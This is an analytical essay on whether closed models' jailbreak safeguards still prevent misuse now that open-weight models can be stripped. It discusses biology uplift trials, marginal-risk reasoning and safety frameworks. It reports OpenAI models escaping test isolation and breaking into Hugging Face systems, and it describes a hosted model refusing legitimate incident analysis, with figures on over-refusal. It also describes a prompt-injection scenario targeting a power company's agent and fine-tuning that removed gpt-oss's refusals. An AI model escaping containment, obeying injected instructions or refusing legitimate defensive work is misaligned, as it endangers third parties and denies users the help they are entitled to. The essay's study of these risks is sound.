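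Criminals' conversations are another source of evidence. In June 2026, Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, said that people who download the model no longer need to buy stolen keys or chatbots made for criminals. The forum discussions show interest in open-weight models, but not how many attacks used one. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that most hackers still lacked the skill to use AI to attack on a much larger scale.

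### Data that would settle the question

Seized computers would provide the most direct evidence. Investigators could check whether a suspect had a model on the machine, whether someone had stripped its safeguards, and whether the suspect had tried a closed service first. If police forces published these findings for every terrorism or major hacking case that involved AI, researchers could count how often suspects switched from closed models to open ones. The count would still overrepresent closed models if many of the arrests came from developers' tips, so police would also need to report how each investigation began.

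Companies could also compare records of the people they ban. They already share some information, and a tip from OpenAI helped Anthropic find a Kenyan propaganda operation. If the companies that host open-weight models took part, they could estimate how many banned people reappear on another service, and how soon. The estimate would cover people who switch between hosted models but miss anyone who moved to private hardware.

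Sudden changes in access could also help show which models people misuse. Hosting companies could check whether they received more requests about hacking or biology while Fable 5 was unavailable in June 2026. An increase would be hard to interpret, though, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the same month and many people would have wanted to try it anyway.

Researchers could avoid that problem with an experiment in which skilled volunteers do a long, harmless task with a closed model, and the model refuses some of them partway through. Those volunteers could then reword their requests, try another service, set up an open-weight model or give up. The researchers would learn how often people switch, how much time switching takes and how much worse their results are. Volunteers don't fear arrest, though, so the experiment would probably underestimate how much a real attacker values a model that keeps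 no logs.

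## The case that closed frontier models still decide severe misuse

Closed models may still matter most for severe misuse, even though stripped models are cheap and some attackers will switch to them. The most dangerous abilities appear in closed models first, and the delay before open-weight models catch up gives defenders time to prepare. Providers of closed models can also catch people who misuse them, and few people have the hardware and skill to run the largest open-weight models. These arguments are stronger for attacks on well-defended computer networks than for known biological weapons, where open-weight models may already be good enough to help.

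### Dangerous abilities appear first in closed models

Open-weight models gained the ability to build full software exploits only in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had it. An attacker who wanted this ability in May had to steal access to a closed model or get past its safeguards.

One objection is that such a lead lasts only months, so a group that expects to spend two years on an attack can wait for the next open-weight model.

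But delaying attackers' access to a new ability prevents some harm even if nobody uses the time to prepare. If the ability would lead to one successful attack a year on average, a six-month delay prevents half an attack on average, unless the same people just attack later. This benefit comes once for each new ability, not every year.

### When a lead matters

Suppose an attack needs a model that scores 100 on some scale of ability. The best closed model scores 120 and the best open-weight model without safeguards scores 90, so the closed model's safeguards determine whether anyone can use AI for the attack. Six months later the scores are 140 and 110. The lead is still 30 points, but the attacker no longer needs the closed model. Its safeguards now matter only for what the extra 30 points add, such as a better chance of success or a harder attack that needs a score of 130.

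A lead therefore matters most when the threshold for some serious harm lies between the two models' abilities. In practice, thresholds are rarely sharp. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that they are clearer in hacking, where a model can act directly on computers, than in biology, where a person still has to get materials and do the laboratory work successfully. It predicts that dangerous biological ability will arrive as a gradual increase in uplift.

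Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

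These thresholds can't show how much a jailbreak adds to the danger from open-weight models. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. A model can provide large uplift over that baseline and still give an attacker little more help than an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards.

Open-weight models have probably reached something like CB-1 too. In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic training make such weapons. CAISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which came out seven months after Opus 4. If open-weight models are nearly as good at biology as at other subjects, the best of them have passed the level that first worried Anthropic. Hardly anyone has directly tested how well these models do at biology, so this is an inference.

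| Attack | Best closed models | Best open-weight models | What closed-model safeguards can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a known biological weapon | Can meaningfully help, according to Anthropic | Can probably help | How good the help is |
| Developing a new biological weapon | Can't yet replace the rare experts, according to Anthropic | Presumably can't either | Little now, but a great deal if a closed model gets there first |
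| Breaking into a small, weakly defended network | The most reliable succeed in most test runs | Sometimes succeed | How reliable the attack is |
| Breaking into a well-defended network | Succeeded in UK AISI's hardest test | Would probably fail | Whether AI can carry out the attack at all |

The first row would matter less if AI gave little practical help with biology, and several trials have tried to measure that help.

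### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial that gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The trial let 77 randomly chosen participants use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the participants using them were roughly in the position of someone who had already bypassed those classifiers.

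Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the comparison is weak evidence either way. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results were more favourable to AI. With AI, 68.8% of participants grew human cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% without it. The AI group also got further through almost every step of the work. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

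One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing. Another is that the models often gave bad advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* when they reread the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

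The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore as high as 41%, not the 21% the original count implied. Those 29 may have been the more able participants, so the others might have done worse even with good advice. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, which suggests a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

Mak and other scientists at SecureBio also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The cell-growing results partly support them, since more than half of the people without AI learned a technique the researchers had expected novices to find hard.

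AI made a much larger difference when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

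The laboratory trial can't show how much less a stripped open-weight model would have helped, because Hong and colleagues blocked every model from other companies. It suggests that in mid-2025 even the best closed models, with their classifiers off, gave novices only modest practical help. Classifiers therefore couldn't have prevented much novice misuse then, whatever open-weight models could do. Repeating the trial with 2026 models could change that conclusion. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a study found fivefold uplift.

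### Trained biologists

Studies of misuse may need to test experts instead of novices. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift for experts matters more for the worst risks and will come sooner.

In a trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten using Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the ten using the older Opus 4.5.

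This comes about as close as any of the evidence to measuring how much a short lead matters in biology, because Mythos Preview appeared only about two months after Opus 4.6. But the groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the others had three. That may help explain why Opus 4.5 seemed to do better than Opus 4.6.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the newer model leaves four critical failures in a protocol and the older one leaves seven. A skilled biologist with an 80% chance of finding and fixing each failure would repair the whole protocol 41% of the time with the newer model (0.8⁴) and 21% of the time with the older one (0.8⁷). A novice with a 20% chance of fixing each would succeed about 0.16% of the time with the newer model and almost never with the older one. A lead of this size would roughly double the expert's chances but leave the novice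 very likely to fail.

Later models seem to replace more of the expertise a user would otherwise need. Anthropic asked six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, to use Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist did better than all three pairs with a specialist. Graders estimated the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the pairs finished in 16 hours. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, but every plan had critical gaps.

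If a closed model reaches CB-2 before open-weight models do, its safeguards could determine for some months whether people can get AI help with new kinds of weapon. Anthropic currently judges whether its own models have reached CB-2. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, urges the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger trials with people, and commission independent risk assessments.

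### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) that open-weight models past the lower threshold, able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons, would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. That is an average over many possible years, in most of which nobody would die this way.

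The estimate starts from COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people by Greenblatt's count. Greenblatt thinks such open-weight models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 30 million). Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt does stress that a few extreme outcomes account for much of the expected harm, and that one widely reported attack could inspire others.

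Nobody knows how many moderately competent people want to start a pandemic, so the figure is very uncertain. In the comments on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, one reader thought 0.1% was too low. Another compared the estimate with the historical average for epidemics, equivalent to about 2.4 million deaths a year at today's population. On that comparison, the open-weight models would increase expected epidemic deaths by about 4%.

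The estimate compares a world with these open-weight models to one without them, where closed models are well guarded. If closed models were easy to jailbreak, would-be terrorists could already get similar help, and publishing the weights would add fewer deaths. Once open-weight models provide that help, guarding closed models of equal ability prevents few deaths. Jailbreak resistance alone therefore doesn't account for all of the estimated 100,000 deaths a year.

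Jailbreak resistance in closed models can prevent severe misuse until open-weight models catch up. If that takes six months, Greenblatt's figure implies that good safeguards would prevent about 50,000 expected deaths, as a one-time benefit. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, preventing 5,000 deaths would justify a lot of work on classifiers. But every closed model above the capability threshold has to be well guarded, and Greenblatt doubted that they were. Greenblatt estimated a roughly 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, which was on sale without such safeguards, was already above that threshold.

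Despite the estimate, Greenblatt thinks people who worry most about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against releasing open-weight models at this level. Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the large companies retrain a model and examine its internal workings, which helps them study how to prevent a takeover. Open weights also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these benefits probably outweigh the estimated deaths, and that fighting supporters of open models would be politically damaging.

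Greenblatt does not campaign for such releases either, calling them "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. The balance of risk and benefit would change if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, or if open-weight models became capable enough to speed up AI research significantly or to copy themselves and survive without human help. Greenblatt also wants developers who publish weights to filter out dangerous virology data, a step that might cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

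### Time to prepare

A delay is worth more if defenders use it. In hacking, they can make attacks harder by fixing flaws, so a model that could break into a system one month may fail the next. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and government agencies before releasing a similar model to the public. SecureBio says this gave them time to find and strengthen exposed systems, but adds that it worked only because one company chose to do it.

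Jailbreak resistance mattered for only part of the more than four months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. For about the first two months, Anthropic kept the model from the public. Jailbreak resistance began to matter when Fable 5 went on general sale in June.

The best objection is that many defenders can't do much in a few months, so the time mostly helps those who update quickly. If defenders fix 20% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, about a third will still be vulnerable after five months (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Hospitals are likely to be among the slowest, because they can't easily switch off equipment that patients depend on, and the manufacturers may no longer provide updates. The rush to fix flaws could even make hospitals less safe, since GLM-5.3 can turn published security fixes into working exploits.

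Preparation takes even longer in biology. A new vaccine needs laboratory work, trials and factories, and six months of warning about AI won't speed these up much. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes giving trusted scientists and public-health agencies advanced models before less responsible people can use similar ones for harm. But it acknowledges that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing and clinical systems. Much of its plan, such as better outbreak detection, would take longer than the current lead.

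Screening of synthetic DNA orders could improve faster. Greenblatt thinks better screening software and serious checks on customers could eliminate most of the risk from amateurs, though not from people using more advanced AI to develop new weapons. The obstacle is partly political. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, US screening rules don't bind the whole private market. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes the first serious bipartisan bill to require screening, but also continued disruption from changes in federal funding. Companies could install screening software within six months, but passing a law that requires them to use it may take longer.

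### Monitoring, hardware and skill

Someone who jailbreaks a closed model for a long project still risks being caught, because the developer has a record of the conversations. Anthropic's discovery of five worrying biology projects shows that a developer can notice such work. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that no law required the company to act.

Critics point out that attackers can avoid the risk of being caught through monitoring by running a stripped model on private hardware. Attackers who switch for this reason lose nothing if the private model is just as useful, but if it is worse, monitoring has reduced the danger even without catching anyone. The argument from monitoring therefore depends on closed models keeping a useful lead.

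Running the private copy takes hardware and skill, but money is a weak barrier. At the earlier estimate of $32 an hour, renting enough GPUs to run GLM-5.3 would cost about $5,400 for a week of continuous use, or $280,000 for a year. An attacker who rented them only when needed could use them for a few hundred hours over a year for around $10,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, so $5,400 would buy about 108 million output tokens if the customer paid for nothing else.

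Renting hardware leaves a payment record, and the rental company may ask for identification, although it wouldn't normally look at what the customer does with the model. A cautious person could avoid this by running a smaller model at home. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card have taken up to a year to match the best AI, so the hardware barrier gives defenders several more months against someone working alone, but very little extra time against a funded group.

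The skill an attacker needs is harder to estimate. An attacker can download a model that someone else has stripped, but restoring knowledge that a developer filtered out takes suitable data and more training. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that nobody has rigorously studied how the cost of this training grows for the largest models. If few people can do this training, the shortage of skill could protect against new weapons-related models for a while, but not against a model that is already online in stripped form.

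### When the attacker can't choose the model

Switching to an open-weight model does not help an attacker whose target is somebody else's AI agent. Many people now let agents read their email, browse websites and use their accounts. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a message or web page and hopes that an agent will follow them. If it does, the attacker has hijacked the agent.

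Suppose a power company uses an agent to manage its maintenance records, and an attacker wants the agent to reveal the passwords for the control system. A stripped model might help the attacker write the hidden instructions, but only the company's agent has access to the passwords. If that agent's model resists the instructions, the attack fails, however many stripped models are online. This matches the case with no open-weight model in the earlier invented example, where better safeguards kept their full benefit of 3.0 attacks prevented.

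Resistance to hijacking is most valuable against targeted attacks. A thief who doesn't care whom they rob can look for a victim whose agent runs on a weaker model, but someone who wants to attack a particular power company can't switch targets. This resistance helps prevent severe misuse only when the agent has access to something important.

Resistance to prompt injection also matters for open-weight models, because a company running one has no reason to strip safeguards that protect the company itself. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a closed model, reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some settings.

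Progress on ordinary jailbreaks helps against a stranger's hidden instructions only where the same defence works against both. Training a model to recognise manipulation might do that, but a biology classifier would not protect the power company, because a request to copy a file to another address contains no biology and is often innocent.

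## Marginal risk and the decisions based on it

When developers decide whether to publish a model's weights, or how closely to guard a closed model, they often ask about marginal risk, the difference that the decision makes:

marginal risk = risk if the developer goes ahead − risk if it doesn't

The term "marginal risk" entered the debate over open-weight models largely through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). They define it as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. To estimate it, they say, a researcher should name a specific threat and attacker, describe the existing risk and defences, show what open models add, consider how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and state any remaining uncertainty. Only one of the seven earlier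 studies they examined did all of this.

The answer can depend on the kind of misuse. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues thought open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools, but added considerably to the risk of people making fake sexual images of real people. Their view of software flaws is now out of date, since GLM-5.3 can build working exploits on its own. They also warned that their method can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of openness or cover unforeseen risks.

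### Who goes first

Developers can use marginal risk to justify publishing a model on the grounds that similar ones already exist, or to justify relaxing a closed model's safeguards on the grounds that open-weight models have no lasting safeguards.

In the earlier invented example, the 60 people stopped by better safeguards each had a 2% chance of success with a stripped model instead of 5%. If a rival then published a model as capable as the closed one, each would have a 5% chance again, and the expected number of successful attacks would rise by 1.8. But if the closed model's developer had already dropped its safeguards, the 60 would have gone back to that model, and the rival's release would not increase the expected number of successful attacks.

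Likewise, dropping the closed model's safeguards adds 1.8 successful attacks if no open-weight model is as capable, and none if an open-weight model is. Whichever developer acts first adds all the harm, and the other can truthfully claim to add none.

Jailbreak resistance in closed models therefore increases the marginal risk of releasing the weights of an equally capable model. A developer will underestimate that risk if it compares its open-weight model with everything a closed model can do, rather than with what attackers can get the closed model to do.

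### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it worse at science questions. They then trained it further in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and exercises such as finding errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions.

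On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat the company's closed o3 model on one test, by one point, and did worse on the rest. On outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It also clearly beat other open-weight models at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The hacking training achieved little. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

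OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level it calls High, at which a model could meaningfully help novices make known biological weapons. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models but didn't advance them much, and OpenAI published the model. In the 2026 version of their paper, Wallace and colleagues describe the net new harm as limited.

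The study probably overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added, which strengthens this conclusion. The researchers gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated how dangerous rival open-weight models could become.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. It depends on OpenAI having been right that o3 was below the High level, and Greenblatt was far from sure of that. The researchers also used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what a successful jailbreaker could get. This is fair if o3 was easy to jailbreak, but OpenAI could improve o3's safeguards later, which it could not do for copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded.

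Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a baseline that keeps changing, under its own framework and without outside oversight. OpenAI's tests gave the public a good deal of information about gpt-oss, but within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

### Inkling and release in stages

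Thinking Machines, a company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that because Inkling wasn't among the most capable models, the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models.

The company tested whether Inkling had dangerous knowledge and could put it to use. It also gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which covered weapons and hacking, and fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous it could become. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

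Thinking Machines considers a lack of new dangerous abilities important but not sufficient. It therefore also considered whether Inkling would make existing abilities easier to use, for instance because people can customise it or give it images and sound. This is sensible, because a model that matches its rivals on every test could still help more attackers if it runs on cheaper hardware.

For more capable models, the company proposes widening access in stages. A developer might start with a monitored API, then offer fine-tuning on its own servers, and give vetted defenders access before everyone else. At each stage, it would choose the most open option the evidence supports. Anything it learned before the last stage could still change its decision.

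Thinking Machines adds that a model held back today may become less risky as the world changes. Defenders could fix the flaws the model can exploit, and that would be a good reason to publish it. But its marginal risk would also fall if a rival published something equally dangerous. A developer that waits for marginal risk to fall should therefore say which of these has happened.

### Small steps that add up

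Each open-weight release can add very little risk while the total keeps growing. Suppose the best model stripped of its safeguards gives each of 60 attackers a 2% chance of success, and every new release raises that chance by a quarter of a percentage point. Suppose also that a closed model would give each attacker a 5% chance if they could jailbreak it, but they can't.

| Open-weight releases | Success rate with the best stripped model | Successes added by the latest release | Successes added in total |
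|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.25% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 3.5% | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 5% | 0.15 | 1.8 |

Each of the 12 developers can correctly report adding only 0.15 successful attacks, but together they have added 1.8, which is as many as the closed model's safeguards were preventing. In practice the closed model would probably improve too, so its safeguards might still prevent some attacks, but the total harm from stripped models would have grown anyway.

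The ratchet objection to marginal risk is that a series of releases can reach a dangerous level of risk without any one of them being a clear jump. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. To avoid the problem, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI recommend considering a model's absolute risk alongside its marginal risk.

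The calculation leaves out that a release can also speed up the next one. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. With the fixed baseline, the twelfth developer would have to report 1.8 extra attacks instead of 0.15. But the fixed baseline can't show whether keeping the twelfth model private would help, since eleven others are already public. Developers need the total (1.8) to judge whether the situation has become unacceptable, and the amount their own model adds (0.15) to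 judge what their decision can change.

### One developer's restraint

The usual reply is that a developer achieves little by withholding its model. *Beyond the Binary* notes that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. If the sixth developer in the example kept its model private, the seventh would soon raise the success rate to 3.75% anyway. The sixth would have prevented at most 0.15 successful attacks and might have lost its customers to the seventh.

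Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open models can push their use to places with less supervision. Gomes cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of advanced AI chips despite US export controls. The smuggling shows that people will evade restrictions on something valuable, but it is weak evidence about terrorists, who don't have a chip buyer's money or contacts.

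The reply is right about developers in the middle of the pack but wrong about a developer with a clear lead. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, attackers would have had access about four months sooner to a model that could build full exploits, and no rival's release would have given them that ability in the meantime. Several developers holding back together could also prevent attacks that one developer holding back alone could not. In the example, an agreement to stop after the sixth release would prevent 0.9 successful attacks, provided everybody kept to it.

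### What companies promise if rivals are careless

By October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks took rivals' models into account, according to Williams and colleagues. This can produce strange results. Meta, for example, treated a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model, so if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would meet the test.

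In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, that allows it to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, publicly acknowledge that it is changing its requirements, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it.

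The last condition offers little protection when the rival is an open-weight model, because a stripped model has no safeguards and almost any safeguard would be stronger. OpenAI is therefore limited mainly by its own judgement about overall risk, and Williams and colleagues explain why a company could get that wrong. Attackers may not know about the rival model, may find it hard to switch, or may gain by using both models together. In each case, weaker safeguards on the closed model would increase the danger even if the two models were equally capable.

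Williams and colleagues also doubt that companies can measure their rivals' abilities and safeguards accurately. This is less of a problem with open-weight models, since anyone with enough hardware can test them, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the framework was being replaced, so the clause may change. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on September 1, when it classed Astra as its first model with Critical hacking ability and required stronger safeguards for it. A few days earlier, a rival had released GLM-5.3's weights, which gave OpenAI an argument for relaxing its safeguards.

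Anthropic's policy of May 2025 let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the plans that don't depend on rivals include keeping its classifiers against known chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its original ones. Under this plan, a stripped model that could help make such weapons would not be a reason to weaken the classifiers.

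Anthropic makes no such promise for its more ambitious recommendations. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, but only if it has a clear lead or its competitors can make such a case for their own models. "Highly capable" here means able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, so a lead in hacking ability alone wouldn't trigger the promise.

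GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about these limits is better than commitments a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That concern is reasonable because Anthropic kept a minimum level of protection against known weapons, and a company that copied only its argument about rivals would have no such minimum.

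### Refusals that stop defenders

Some people think American AI models already refuse too many requests. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, sees no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without difficulty, and thinks the limits only make American companies less competitive. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes him approvingly in a July 2026 letter, *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026).

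Ng's example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. During an internal test of their hacking ability, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a commercially hosted model, but the model refused on safety grounds. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, which also avoided sending passwords and other sensitive data to anyone else.

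This refusal hindered legitimate work and probably had no benefit, because an attacker could have gotten the same analysis from GLM-5.2. Such cases may be common, because legitimate users far outnumber attackers. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in 1,000 security requests is malicious, and a classifier blocks 95% of malicious requests and 5% of legitimate ones. It will block about 50 legitimate requests for each malicious one. If the attacker can get equal help from a stripped model, those 50 refusals have no benefit.

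But Sacks's argument works only for tasks on which the Chinese model is about as good as the American one. The best American models can break into well-defended networks that a Chinese model probably couldn't, so refusing to help with such an attack prevents harm. Developers should compare models task by task, because a rule that allowed American models to do anything Chinese models don't refuse would be much too broad. Ng doesn't propose such a rule, and accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests.

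The attack isn't good evidence against safeguards either. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was running the models with reduced safeguards so that it could test them fully.

Companies can also make safeguards less of an obstacle to defenders by giving vetted ones fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. This would have helped Hugging Face only if it had obtained access before the attack, because a company dealing with a break-in can't wait days for approval. Smaller organisations may never apply, so an open-weight model may remain their most dependable option.

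### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai faced a harder decision than OpenAI or Thinking Machines did. GLM-5.3 was far better at building exploits than any earlier open-weight model, so the company couldn't plausibly argue that publishing it would add almost nothing. It settled on the two-week delay, with early access for selected security partners.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. The company said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

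The delay was useful but short. If defenders fix 20% of vulnerable systems a month, as in the earlier example, they fix only about 11% in two weeks. Work on the safeguards gained even less time, since people had uploaded modified versions within days. Early access for security partners was probably the most valuable measure, because fixed flaws stay fixed even if someone removes the model's refusals.

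In its proposals on cyber defence, OpenAI urges governments and companies to equip defenders before offensive abilities become widely available. It describes the present as a brief period in which defenders may have the advantage. For the abilities GLM-5.3 has, that period ended when Z.ai published the model's weights.

### What US rules can reach

*Beyond the Binary* found in July 2025 that no enforceable US framework specifically governed the development or release of open-weight models. President Trump had rescinded the Biden administration's reporting requirements for advanced AI in January 2025, and the remaining federal guidelines were voluntary. In August 2026, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones.

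A U.S. rule on publishing weights would bind American developers most directly. Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so the rule could block future American models like gpt-oss or Inkling without affecting Chinese ones like GLM. The government could also require American websites and cloud companies to stop hosting certain models. That would mainly hinder casual users, since people could still download the weights from sites abroad.

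Any rule would also have to apply before the release, because nobody can switch off a published model as Anthropic switched off Fable 5.
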